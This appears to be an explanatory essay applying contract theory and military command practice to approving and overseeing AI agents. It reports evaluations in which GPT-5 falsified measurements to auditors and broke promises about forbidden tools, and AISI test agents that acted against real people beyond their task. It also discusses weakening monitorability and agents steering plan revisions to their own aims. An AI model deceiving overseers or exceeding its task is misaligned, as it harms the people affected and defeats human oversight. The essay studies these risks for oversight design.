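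An AI agent might differ from the doctors in two ways. First, it might feel no resentment. Its shading rate would then be zero, the loss with no concern for the other side would be 2 instead of 5, and guiding principles would have one less problem to address. Second, an AI can do harm without any grievance, because it scores higher on a version of the plan that the approver would reject. Guiding principles reduce that danger only if the agent gives them weight when choosing between versions of the plan.

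### Evidence from companies and the laboratory

The hospital example comes from a dispute on Vancouver Island, Canada. The local health authority hired a group of doctors in 2008, and in 2009 and 2010 it failed to act on their repeated requests for more paid hours. Some doctors eventually refused to admit patients from the emergency room, and in 2015 the authority temporarily suspended the hospital privileges of several of them. The two sides began to explore a relational contract in 2016 and signed one in July 2018.

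The contract didn't mention pandemics, but in 2020 Covid-19 cut the number of patients by 60%, and those who remained were sicker. The doctors rearranged their schedules to reduce their hours, and therefore their pay, without anyone losing a job. Jean Maskey, one of the doctors, said the principles were "at the root of why our relationship is no longer contentious".

Frydlinger and Hart report similar improvements elsewhere. In the Netherlands, the services company ISS had learned to perform well mainly when its client Accenture was measuring it, and Accenture gave poor scores for work that merely met the contract's requirements. Both practices seem to have faded after the companies adopted guiding principles in 2017. Another ISS client, PwC, agreed to absorb a rise in security costs. An ISS manager thought PwC would have refused under an ordinary contract.

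These cases are encouraging but weak evidence that the principles themselves made the difference. There are only about five of them, all successes, with no comparison group. Most of the evidence is participants' own explanations after the fact. The Canadian parties turned to the method after more than two years of failed negotiations, so things might have improved anyway. Every deal also involved other changes, such as regular meetings and new terms, and Frydlinger and Hart say they can't be sure how much the principles contributed. Frydlinger helped develop the method and advises companies that use it, although he did not work on these deals.

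Evidence from a controlled experiment is more mixed. In *Building an Equilibrium*, Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues (2021) had pairs of buyers and sellers play a repeated trading game. The pairs knew that the game would change, but not how. Before they began, each pair could write a non-binding agreement. Of 60 pairs left to themselves, 18 stated a broad principle, while 41 stated only a rule for the original game. After the change, the pairs with principles earned an average of 1,752 points, compared with 1,348 for those with rules.

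The researchers then prompted another 61 pairs to think in terms of principles, and 52 wrote one. Average earnings after the change were almost the same as in the unprompted group, which suggests that some of the original advantage came from the kind of pair that states a principle unprompted. More of the prompted pairs reached the best level of quality straight after the change, but some buyers paid less than their sellers expected. Among the prompted pairs that planned to start at the top quality of 10, those whose price expectations also matched went on to average 9.4, while the others averaged 6.6, a decline that looks a lot like shading.

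The experiment also separated knowing what an agreement requires from acting on it. Before the game changed, the researchers described three possible new situations and asked participants what their agreement required in each and what they would do. Among the unprompted pairs, those with principles were not significantly more likely to agree on what was required, but they were 92% more likely to have both partners do what each thought the agreement required. Their main advantage seems to have been that they were more willing to follow the agreement, and prompting other pairs to write a principle only partly reproduced this.

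### Terms that nobody writes down

People also follow many norms that no contract mentions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Later, someone puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward includes no penalty for doing so. A human worker paid by the box will walk around the vase even if the contract doesn't mention vases.

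The worker treats the contract as containing an implied term against breaking things. Law and culture supply that term, and the worker expects that ignoring it will lead to a deduction from wages, a lost job, a bad reputation or a feeling of guilt. Similarly, the hospital director in the earlier example would not expect to have to tell the project manager that destroying patient records is unacceptable.

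Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI will need to draw on the same outside sources. They do not propose building in a fixed list of values, because the right answer varies too much with the circumstances. Nobody will care about the vase if the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, but those patients may care a great deal if the vase is sacred to them. The AI must be able to predict which actions the people around it would condemn. This differs from learning what any one person prefers, because an approver might be happy with a plan that the wider community would consider wrong.

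"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" requires an AI both to predict when people would condemn an action and to weigh that condemnation against taking it. People develop shame and guilt early in life, so they usually have both abilities, but an engineer has to build both into an AI. Today's language models can readily explain why a worker should walk around a vase, so the first requirement is much closer to being met than it was in 2018. But an AI that predicts disapproval perfectly and gives it no weight will still knock over the vase whenever that is the quickest route.

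### AI constitutions as guiding principles

AI developers now publish documents that resemble guiding principles. In January 2026, Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models, which sets out how Claude should behave and what values it should hold. According to Fortune (2026), the company was moving from simply listing principles to explaining the reasons behind them. A spokesperson said that to show good judgment in new situations, models need to generalize from broad principles. The Army similarly emphasizes telling subordinates why a task matters.

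OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) opens with the company's general aims, such as preventing serious harm, but OpenAI uses these aims differently from how a commander uses intent. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. Models should instead follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and should respect both the letter and the spirit of those instructions. The general aims are mainly for settling ambiguities. This limits the damage if a model misjudges what would benefit humanity, but when its instructions fail, the model has less guidance than a subordinate officer would.

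OpenAI provides default behaviours and lists of considerations for models to use when a user's instructions have gaps. Models should avoid irreversible actions, keep their actions in proportion to the task and spare users unpleasant surprises. These considerations apply to the vase even though they don't mention it. OpenAI also argues that more intelligent models will still need such guidance, because intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another. Even an AI that understands a community's norms perfectly will find no settled answer where people disagree.

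The documents in which AI developers state what they want from a model do much of what guiding principles do in a contract, but they resemble those principles less in how they are supposed to influence the agent. Frydlinger and Hart think guiding principles work better when both parties discuss and agree on them than when one side imposes them. An AI developer writes the document and then trains the model to comply.

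*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) shows one way to do this on a small scale. The researchers wrote a short specification for a single value from an AI constitution, such as "non-condescending engagement". They had one AI model turn the specification into 5,000 examples of prompts and suitable responses, then trained other models on those examples. They repeated the process for 66 values.

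A developer can try to train a model to care about fairness, an option that no contracting party has. The health authority had to hope that its doctors already cared about it. The premise that the agent must already have the inclination therefore applies to a document given to a finished model, but not necessarily to a document used in training. Training may fail, though, because a model could learn to produce the right responses without giving the underlying value any weight in other situations.

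### Do AI models give these principles weight?

OpenAI has measured how often its models comply with its specification across a broad set of test scenarios. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, then fell slightly to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI interprets the results as a real improvement, although part of the rise comes from judging older models by newer rules. The company has since released more advanced models.

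A model may fail a compliance test because it misread the situation or because it preferred another goal, so compliance rates do not separate knowing a norm from giving it weight. A model may also pass for the wrong reason. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training "for unintended reasons" and then behave differently in situations that training did not cover.

Tests that put a norm in conflict with another goal are more revealing. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes submitted false measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations. It also broke explicit promises never to use forbidden tools. The model probably knew it was breaking a norm in both cases, since it had made the promises itself and had no reason to falsify a measurement unless the true one would cause trouble. By contrast, the experiments that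 Frydlinger and Hart review suggest that making a promise can make people much more cooperative.

GPT-5 did these things less often than OpenAI's earlier o3 model, so the results do not suggest that training is useless. Apollo also found that the goals in a model's instructions significantly affected how deceptive it was. The simplest reading is that honesty has some weight for these models, but a strongly stated goal can outweigh it. In Frydlinger and Hart's example, a small weight prevented only a small part of the loss.

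Outsiders have limited means of checking how much weight a model gives its principles. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds significant gaps in the existing evidence that models follow their specifications. An evaluator could apply the earlier test for commander's intent by comparing a model's account of what its specification requires with what it then does, much as Gibbons and colleagues did with their buyers and sellers. Compliance is more reassuring the more the model gives up by complying, so the test is most informative when the model has a strong incentive to break its specification.

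## Revising the plan after work has begun

An agent that knows the approver's intent, or shares guiding principles with the approver, can often settle a detail without asking. But some events make the approved plan wrong, and the approver then has to decide again after part of the work is done and part of the money is spent. Armies and businesses handle this very differently, mainly because a commander can change an order alone, while a contract changes only if both sides agree.

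### How armies change an order

Commanders usually change an order during an operation by issuing a fragmentary order, which covers only the parts that have changed. According to an Army task sheet hosted by the University of Toledo, the fragmentary order should follow the same sequence as the original, which makes it easier to see where each change belongs. It can be oral or written, and it also notifies higher and neighbouring commands. *Combat Orders*, an appendix to an older Army manual, describes fragmentary orders and warning orders (which give early notice) as the normal means of communicating in combat.

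In the earlier example, the enemy destroys the bridge that a division was supposed to take. The general's fragmentary order might name a new crossing point and leave the purpose, the Friday deadline and everyone else's tasks unchanged.

Commanders also prepare some changes in advance. A branch is an alternative for a possible event, such as a route to a ford in case the bridge is down. A sequel is an operation that follows the current one, and a staff may prepare different sequels for success, stalemate and defeat. A decision point is a time or place at which the commander expects to make a choice. For the division, it might be the junction where the road to the ford leaves the road to the bridge, since a column that has passed it would lose hours by turning back.

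Preparing a branch lets the commander compare the options calmly, before anyone has passed the point where they diverge. But a branch covers only an event that somebody thought of, and no staff could prepare for every combination of even those events. Ten events that may or may not happen produce 1,024 combinations.

Changing an order also takes time. The U.S. Army quotes its 1905 field regulations, which advised against detailed instructions when an order would be slow to arrive, because the situation might change in the meantime. The order should instead stress "the object to be attained" and leave the means open. Commander's intent and fragmentary orders therefore substitute for each other, and an agent must rely more on intent when its approver is slower to respond.

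### Why renegotiation works in theory

Two companies have no common commander, so they must bargain over any change. In the textbook account, they will reach an efficient outcome, one that no further change could improve for both. The hospital doctors in the earlier example would pay the health authority for its concession. Frydlinger and Hart prove a version of this result, in which a contract that fixes a price and permits renegotiation produces the largest possible total for the two sides.

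The result depends on the assumptions that both sides are rational, care only about their own payoffs, and have the same information, including what each change would be worth to the other. Each side must also be able to pay for the changes it wants, be indifferent to risk, and trust the other to keep the new bargain. The bargaining must waste nothing.

Hart gives an example in which a sensible deal fails because one side is short of money. A manager owes an investor 80 today but has only 40. The project's assets will earn 100 next year if they stay in place, but the investor could sell them now for 60. Both would gain if the investor waited in return for, say, 70 of next year's 100. But nothing would force the manager to hand over the 70, so the investor sells now, and together they end up with 40 less than if the assets had stayed in place.

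Even when both sides have money, resentment can prevent a deal, as Frydlinger and Hart assume it does in the doctors' case.

### The hold-up problem

An efficient deal maximizes the total value for both sides, but the approver can still lose money on it. Suppose an approver sinks 6 into a project that will be worth 10 when finished, and only one agent can finish it. Halfway through, the agent asks for new terms. The approver can't recover the 6, so the two bargain over the whole 10. If they split it equally, the approver gets 5 and has lost 1. Economists call it hold-up when the agent uses the approver's sunk commitment to extract better terms.

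If a replacement could instead finish the job and leave the approver with 4, the approver would accept no less than 4, and the two sides would bargain only over the other 6. An even split of that 6 gives the approver 3 more, for a total of 7 and a gain of 1. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), a background paper for that year's economics prize, uses the same rule, under which each side gets what it could earn alone plus half of what they gain by cooperating. If the alternative is worth a, the approver gets a + (10 − a)/2, or 5 + a/2, and breaks even when a is 2.

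The outcome also depends heavily on who makes the offers. If the agent can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, it needs to give the approver barely more than the approver would get without a deal. If the approver makes the only offer, the agent should accept even one that gives it almost nothing, assuming it loses nothing by finishing and has no better use for its time.

| Value of the approver's alternative | Approver's net result with an equal split | If the agent makes the only offer | If the approver makes the only offer |
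|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −6 | +4 |
| 2 | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| 4 | +1 | −2 | +4 |
| 8 | +3 | +2 | +4 |

Hart's own example is a power plant built next to a coal mine. The contract cannot list every impurity that might matter, so the mine may later be entitled to deliver high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig but costly to burn. The mine can then demand a high price for cleaner coal, because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive. A power company that foresees this may build at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport. In the numerical example, an approver with no alternative would refuse to start, and both sides would lose a project that yields 4 more than it costs.

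An agent could make the approver willing again by paying something in advance, at least 1 in this example. Hart points out that this works only for commitments that a contract can describe. The two companies could specify the plant's location, but perhaps not that its boiler must suit this mine's coal.

A contract could also give the approver the sole right to make offers, though Hart knows of few that do. But if the mine's manager then finds a cheaper way to dig, the power plant lowers its offer, so the manager has little reason to look for one.

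Even buying the mine would not help much if nobody else could run it. The manager, now an employee, could demand a huge rise for switching to cleaner coal, just as an owner could demand a higher price. The approver's protection therefore depends mainly on how easily the agent can be replaced. Hart cites the economist Raghuram Rajan's suggestion that start-ups mature partly by standardizing their work, so that no single person's skills matter too much.

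### Does it matter that nobody foresaw the event?

A better contract might prevent hold-up. In 1988, Hart and John Moore studied how much any contract could achieve if the parties can always renegotiate. In their model, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes it, a buyer and a seller sign a contract and then each make an investment. Both later observe the resulting costs and benefits, but neither can prove them to a court. The contract may include a "message game", a procedure in which the parties report what they know and the terms depend on their reports.

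Such a game needs penalties for lying, and renegotiation weakens them. If the penalty is to cancel a profitable trade, for example, both sides will prefer to waive the penalty, and each knows this when deciding whether to lie. Hart and Moore found that no contract could in general produce efficient investment. The best contract might set only two prices, one for trade and one for no trade, and adding an elaborate game could not improve it.

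The finding depends on Hart and Moore's assumption that no outsider could observe whether the seller had delivered. Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt showed that if a court can observe delivery, a simple option contract is enough for efficient investment. But Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch studied investments that benefit the other party, and found that when this benefit is large enough, a contract gives the parties no advantage over having none.

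*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) questions whether unforeseen events should matter at all. Economists usually assume that the parties cannot describe future events but can still estimate how much they stand to gain or lose, since otherwise they could not decide what to invest. Maskin and Tirole argue that these estimates are enough for the parties to write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know what has happened, as long as they have a way to make each other report payoffs truthfully.

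Hart describes one such procedure. Suppose it costs the mine 40 to supply a load of clean coal, but the mine's manager claims 60 to get a better price. The power plant can challenge the claim and say the cost is 40, and the manager then pays a large fine to a third party. Next, the manager gets an offer to supply the coal at 50, halfway between the two figures. If the manager accepts, that proves the claim was false, because the mine would lose 10 if its cost were really 60. The plant then collects the fine. If the manager refuses, the plant pays a fine instead. A manager who expects all this does best by telling the truth.

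Renegotiation threatens this scheme too. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, Maskin (2002) explains that two parties about to pay a fine to an outsider would rather cancel it and share the money. A manager who expects part of the plant's fine may therefore refuse the offer of 50 to make a valid challenge fail.

Hart and Moore (1999) replied in *Foundations of incomplete contracts* with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. In their model, when the possible circumstances are numerous enough and the parties cannot rule out renegotiation, no procedure of this kind makes them better off than having no contract. Maskin answers that the result also requires parties who don't mind risk. If they dislike risk, the contract can replace the fine with a large even-odds bet between them. The bet deters false challenges because the challenger dislikes the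 risk, but it gives the other side no expected profit from making a valid challenge fail.

Neither side has clearly won, and in 2016 the Academy judged the debate unsettled. Hart later wrote that he was not very comfortable with the assumptions behind the 1999 model. But he knew of no real contract that used a procedure like Maskin and Tirole's, and concluded that people are not fully rational. Maskin concedes that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their payoffs so well.

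The argument is still useful to an approver because a condition about results can cover events that nobody imagined. If the hospital director tells the project manager to come back whenever the expected downtime exceeds two days, the rule applies equally to a flood, a strike or a supplier's bankruptcy. It won't catch a kind of harm that the director never thought to measure, and it depends on the manager's estimate of the downtime. Maskin and Tirole assume that both parties learn the true payoffs, but an approver who delegates often does not learn them.

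A different approach is to limit what the parties may renegotiate. Hart and Moore (2004), in *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, treat a contract as a list of outcomes. The parties commit not to consider anything off the list and bargain freely over the outcomes on it. The director could likewise decide at the start that no revised plan may delete the old records before someone has checked the new ones.

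### Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982

A limit that the approver can lift later gives much weaker protection. On 5 June 1982, Israel's cabinet ordered the army into southern Lebanon to remove the Palestinian military threat to towns in northern Israel, and troops crossed the border the next day. The Center for Israel Education's translation, *1982 Kahan Commission* (2010), describes a plan for a 48-hour operation to take control of territory up to 25 miles north of the border. The objective gradually expanded. The war lasted three years, and Israel did not withdraw completely until 2000. In 1997 The Independent put the deaths at 650 Israelis and 13,000 Lebanese.

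Israelis have argued ever since about whether the defence minister, Ariel Sharon, deceived Prime Minister Menachem Begin and the other ministers. In 1991 the journalist Uzi Benziman wrote in the newspaper Haaretz that Begin knew Sharon had deceived him. Sharon sued for libel and lost in the Tel Aviv District Court in November 1997. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that Judge Moshe Talgam found the government had approved "not … a full-scale war, but a limited operation", while Sharon had planned a large one in advance. The government approved wider actions later, when they "were presented as essential for security needs".

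Sharon's lawyer disputed the whole ruling and said the court had heard no evidence that Begin knew of any deception. The Supreme Court rejected Sharon's appeal in February 2002 on narrower grounds. According to Globes' *Sharon loses appeal in defamation case against “Haaretz”*, it held that Benziman had expressed an opinion in good faith. Justice Eliahu Mazza wrote that historical truth was for historians to decide, so the Supreme Court neither confirmed nor overturned Talgam's view of the war.

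Five years after the invasion, Sharon said in a four-hour speech that the cabinet had backed him throughout, and his former cabinet colleagues all accused him of lying, JTA reported. Begin's son Ze'ev testified at the libel trial that his father had agreed to a more limited operation. Everyone involved had interests to protect. Ministers who approved an unpopular war had reason to say they had been misled, and Sharon had reason to spread the responsibility.

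Documents released since then support the finding that Sharon had planned a larger war. Haaretz's *What Historical Mossad Files Reveal About ’Israel’s Most Planned War’* quotes an account from Israel's foreign intelligence service in which preparations began in mid-1981 and Sharon told the Lebanese Christian leader Pierre Gemayel in January 1982 that Israel was embarking on a full-scale war. The passages are unsigned and undated, and the Prime Minister's Office chose which ones to release. An article in The New York Review of Books draws on documents from the later inquiry, including minutes of meetings between Israeli and Lebanese officials, and also finds a wider political agenda. This evidence is more about what Sharon intended than what he told the cabinet.

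The official inquiry, the Kahan Commission's *The Beirut Massacre* (1983), does not settle that question either, because the commission's mandate covered the killing of civilians by Lebanese militiamen in the Sabra and Shatila camps, not the expansion of the war.

The evidence best supports the view that the first approval was limited, that a larger plan already existed, and that later approvals were wider. A common reading of such cases is that each step creates the facts on which the next request for approval rests. An army that has advanced 25 miles, for example, has a new front line to defend and new enemies within range, so its commander can truthfully call the next advance a security need. Talgam's finding about the later approvals fits this reading, but the evidence does not establish it, because no ruling or inquiry traces the requests one by one. Ministers might have been responding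 to the enemy's actions, or might have come to share the larger aim.

### When each stage makes the next look reasonable

An approver can accept a plan in stages that it would have refused as a whole, even if no one deceives it or miscalculates. Suppose a campaign has four stages that cost 4 each, and yields 10 only when all four are complete. An approver who sees the whole campaign at the start will refuse it, because it loses 6. But once some stages are finished, their cost can't be recovered, so it makes sense to ask only whether the remaining stages are worth their cost.

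| Stages finished | Result of continuing from here | Result of stopping, if withdrawal is free | Result of stopping, if withdrawal costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | +2 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | +6 | 0 | −3 |

If withdrawing loses nothing, the approver will continue only after two stages are complete. An agent who wants the whole campaign must therefore get those two stages approved on other grounds, for instance as a limited operation. If withdrawing loses 3, one stage is enough, because continuing after it loses only 2 more.

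The approver's mistake is to treat the first stage as a small commitment with known consequences. An approver who asked, before approving it, what would be lost by withdrawing later would see that the choice is between doing nothing and carrying out the full campaign. Asking this helps whether the agent has a hidden plan or hasn't thought beyond the first stage.

### AI agents that ask for revised approval

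An AI agent on a long task may also find that the approved plan no longer works and return with a new one. Hold-up is a danger even if the agent doesn't want money. If several revised plans would finish the job, an agent with aims of its own can propose the one it prefers, and the approver will accept it if it is better than stopping. An agent whose aims match the approver's would propose the best plan available, so its strong bargaining position would do no harm.

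The conditions for efficient renegotiation are mostly missing here. The agent usually knows more than the approver about what has changed, and it has no money to compensate the approver for a worse plan.

Armies and AI users also differ in who writes the revision. A commander who issues a fragmentary order decides what it contains. An AI agent typically drafts its own revision, and a busy approver answers yes or no, which is close to letting the agent make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The approver can regain some control by asking for several options, including one that stops the work, or by writing a different instruction. Both take time and some understanding of the task.

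The agent also describes the situation that makes the change necessary. Suppose the hospital uses an AI agent to move its patient records. After three departments, the agent reports that the approved backup method is too slow and asks to skip it for the rest. That may be true, but the backups may be slow because the agent chose to move the three largest departments at once, and the request could leave that out. A more useful request would separate the effects of outside events from those of the agent's own choices. The director would still need some way to check it, particularly after OpenAI shelved a model that was not always honest about what it had done.

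An approver who sees only the latest changes, as in a fragmentary order, can miss a gradual drift. If each of 20 revisions lowers the plan's value by 3% from the previous version, no single revision looks serious, but together they remove 46% of the value. The approver should compare each revised plan with the one first approved.

Frequent requests can also overwhelm the approver. An agent that asks for a decision every ten minutes makes 48 requests in an eight-hour day. If each takes fifteen minutes to check, the approver needs twelve hours. The agent can wait, which wastes much of its speed, or the approver can start agreeing without real scrutiny. The director could reduce the load with branches, deciding in advance what should happen if a backup runs slowly or a department cannot spare its staff. The agent would then only report which branch it had taken. An AI could easily draft hundreds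 of branches, but someone would still have to read them.

An agent that keeps working while it waits for an answer can also remove one of the approver's options. If it keeps moving departments to the new system while the director considers the backup problem, there may be no old system left to return to by evening. Decision points address this when the approver places them just before steps that are hard to undo and the agent stops there until it has an answer.

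Stopping is a practical option only if the approver has kept an alternative. The hospital could run the old system alongside the new one until the move is complete, which costs money but lets the director refuse a bad revision. In the hold-up example, raising the value of the alternative from 0 to 4 was worth 2 to an approver who splits the gains equally, but 4 to one who can only accept or reject a single offer. An approver who mostly answers yes or no should therefore be willing to spend more on a fallback.

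Another copy of an AI agent can start within minutes, but a copy of the same model probably has the same aims and would make much the same request. A real alternative is a different system, or a person, able to take over the work as it stands. Taking over becomes harder each day the agent writes software nobody else has read, so records and standard methods protect the approver much as they protect a growing company from its founder.

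An AI's operator can also enforce some limits more firmly than two companies could. If the agent has no permission to delete the old records, it cannot delete them under any revised plan, however persuasive the request. But a director who can grant that permission may do so under pressure halfway through the move, just as a cabinet can extend its own limit. The limit is firmer if someone with no stake in finishing the project on time must also consent.

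## Reports, checks and audits during execution

An approver can correct a bad choice only after finding out about it, and much of what the approver hears comes from the agent. Armies and businesses have therefore developed ways to check on an agent before, during and after the work.

### Supervision under mission orders

Mission orders leave the method to the subordinate, but the commander must still supervise. Because commanders remain solely responsible for what subordinates do with delegated authority, the U.S. Army requires them to check on subordinates and give direction where needed. In training, where mistakes do less harm, commanders should step in only to prevent a serious problem. Subordinates then practice solving problems, and commanders learn what each of them can do.

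Checks begin before execution. Right after receiving an order, a subordinate gives a confirmation brief, which covers the commander's intent, the unit's own task and how that task relates to those of other units. After making a plan, the subordinate gives a backbrief explaining how the unit will carry out its task. In Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a commander says the confirmation brief exposes gaps in the plan and discrepancies between the commander's plan and those of subordinates.

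These briefings take little time and effort, and they happen while the plan is still easy to change. But a plan can sound right and still fail in practice. A company commander might describe a river crossing perfectly and learn only at a rehearsal that the trucks cannot turn around on the bank. *Types of Rehearsals*, an older report on lessons from U.S. Army training, recommends backbriefs for clarifying intent but rates them below hands-on rehearsals for finding problems. Even so, 38% of task forces at the Army's combat training centers used backbriefs as their only form of rehearsal.

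A backbrief also tests the subordinate's understanding of the expected battle. The company commanders in Shattuck's experiment had all briefed their orders back to their battalion commanders, yet many of their later decisions were not what those commanders expected. A commander can learn more from a backbrief by asking what the subordinate would do if, say, a bridge were down. The commander still has to rely on the subordinate's honesty, since someone who plans to do something else can recite the intent perfectly.

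### Reports and visits

During an operation, the Army wants subordinates to report what they intend to do, where possible, and then do it unless the commander forbids it. This is faster than waiting for permission, but it treats the commander's silence as consent, which is risky if the report never arrived or nobody read it.

Reports may be late or wrong, and subordinates who fear the commander's reaction may hold back bad news. Demanding more reports can make matters worse, because the extra work distracts subordinates from the operation and they may miss the one request that matters. The Army therefore tells commanders to keep a short list of critical information requirements, the facts they need for decisions they expect to make. The hospital director's list might include any record that fails to open, any delay of more than two days and any step that would delete data.

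The Army uses the term "exceptional information" for facts that would have been on the commander's list of what to report had anyone thought of them. Subordinates must report such information immediately, and when in doubt, they should report. An agent with little understanding can follow a list, but recognizing exceptional information requires a good grasp of the commander's intent, and the agent must also be willing to volunteer it.

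Commanders can rely less on reports by going to see for themselves. At Austerlitz in 1805, Napoleon chose a command post from which he could watch most of the enemy force, and signal stations kept him informed about the rest of the battlefield. He followed events on both flanks without directing his subordinates there. A visit lets a commander judge a unit's condition and question the people doing the work, but it shows only one place at one time.

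All of these checks can come too late. When German forces moved through the Ardennes in May 1940, some commanders disregarded the movement plan because they found their assigned routes too restrictive. On the second day, General von Kleist blamed the resulting problems on independent decisions by junior leaders and threatened offenders with the death penalty. The threat might have deterred further deviations from the plan, but the columns had already lost time.

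| Check | What it can reveal | When it fails or comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Backbrief | A misunderstood aim or a gap in the plan | Events turn out differently from the plan |
| Report | A new situation and the subordinate's response | The report is late, wrong, withheld or unread |
| Visit | The state of the work in one place | The important choice happened earlier or elsewhere |
| Audit afterwards | What the agent actually did | Nobody can undo the harm |

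### Which information is worth having

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) studies which information a principal, such as an approver, should use to judge an agent when the principal sees the result of the work but not the agent's effort. His informativeness principle holds that the agent's pay should depend on an extra piece of information if, and only if, it reveals something about the agent's actions that the result does not. The extra information is worthless if, for any given result, its probability is the same whatever the agent did.

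Suppose the hospital's move to a new records system finishes late. Beforehand, the director thought the project manager was equally likely to be careful or careless. The supplier has a 10% chance of an outage, which delays the move however careful the manager is. Without an outage, a careful manager finishes late 10% of the time and a careless one 60% of the time.

| What the director knows | Chance that the manager was careless |
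|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| The move was late | 77% |
| The move was late and there was an outage | 50% |
| The move was late and there was no outage | 86% |

The manager had no influence over the outage, but knowing about it changes what we can infer from the delay about how careful the manager was. A count of complaints adds no information if it depends only on the length of the delay. The manager's claim to have been careful also adds none if careless managers make it just as often.

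Holmström's principle identifies information that has some value, but that information may not be worth collecting. The principle also assumes that the principal knows how likely each signal is under each action. A director who has supervised many such projects might have a rough idea, but someone using an unfamiliar AI system may not know whether a long, confident progress report indicates careful or careless work.

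Contract theorists also distinguish observable facts, which the parties can see, from verifiable facts, which they can prove to an outside judge. The director may see that the manager rushed the tests but be unable to prove it in court, which is a serious problem if the only remedy is a contractual penalty. A director with the right to stop the work can act without that proof.

An approver may be able to verify what an AI agent did without understanding its effects. A log can establish which command an agent ran on a hospital's records, but if nobody at the hospital knows what the command changed, the director cannot yet see that it was a mistake.

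### When audits deter a departure

An audit can discourage an agent from departing from what the approver wants, provided the agent cares about the penalty. Let g be the agent's gain from a departure, F the penalty, p the share of the work that the approver audits, and q the chance that an audit recognizes the departure. An agent that weighs gains and penalties equally and is indifferent to risk will stay in line if

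p × q × F ≥ g.

With a gain of 5 and a penalty of 50, p × q must be at least 10%.

| Chance that an audit recognizes the departure | Share of the work to audit |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |
| 5% | No rate is enough |

In the last row, the expected penalty is only 2.5 even if the approver audits everything, so the agent still gains more than it expects to lose. Doubling the penalty to 100 would be just enough to offset the gain, but only if the approver audited every piece of work. More auditors could not help then, because the approver's ability to recognize a bad detail limits the protection.

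Mistaken accusations weaken the deterrent further, because an agent that behaves well also risks the penalty. If an audit wrongly condemns good work with probability f, the condition becomes p × (q − f) × F ≥ g. If audits recognize 20% of bad work and wrongly condemn 10% of good work, the approver has to audit all of the work instead of half.

An audit can unintentionally have a recognition rate of only 5%. If a faulty transfer damages one patient record in 1,000, an auditor who opens 50 records at random has about a 5% chance of finding a damaged one. Opening 3,000 records raises the chance to 95%. A program could check that many quickly, so better recognition is practical when the approver can define a good result and test for it automatically.

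Ordering more audits does not help the director if the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In the hospital's plan, each of the five choices looks harmless by itself, and only certain combinations destroy records. An auditor who reviews the choices one at a time won't recognize any of the ten bad versions.

An auditor can test the finished records without understanding how the choices interact. But the test comes later than a review of the plan, and if the hospital no longer has the old records, the auditor can only confirm the loss.

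Audits can also protect an approver from an agent that ignores penalties, as long as they lead to correction before the harm is done. But they protect much less than they would if penalties deterred the agent. If audits detect 20% of bad choices, auditing every choice still lets 80% of the bad ones through.

### What an AI's records can show

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute divides oversight of AI into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Armies and businesses check at the same three points, but an approver has two advantages when overseeing an AI that they lack with a human agent.

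An AI agent's actions can be recorded more completely than a soldier's. A commander hears about a soldier's decisions through short radio messages and later recollections, while a computer can record every file an agent opens, every command it runs and every message it sends. If the agent can't control the logging system, this record doesn't depend on what the agent remembers or chooses to report.

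The other advantage is that people can test copies of an AI in advance. The hospital director could have a copy of the agent move fictional records 300 times, with changes to the supplier, the backup method or the order of the departments. No human manager could repeat the project that often, or forget each attempt before starting the next. Everyone who uses the same model can also learn from a fault found in one copy, whereas one officer's mistake reveals little about other officers.

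If all 300 trials succeed, the director can be about 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below 1%. A rate just under 1% would still mean almost 100 failures in 10,000 moves. The trials must also resemble the real work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments indicating that a model's good behaviour in an evaluation may not carry over to deployment.

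Complete records do not prevent harm if people read them only afterwards. Even UK AISI, which specializes in testing AI, had to add checks that could catch a problem while a test was still running. In August 2026, it reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk tests of this kind. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By October, it was able to resume most of its evaluations.

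Monitoring may also be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that in UK AISI's tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) concludes from imperfect indirect measures that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

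Both findings matter because an AI's written reasoning is one of the few sources that can show why it took an action. Losing that reasoning would lower q in the audit condition, even though the log of actions would be just as long. A director who read that the agent had skipped a backup could no longer easily tell whether it had found a better copy or was trying to finish sooner.

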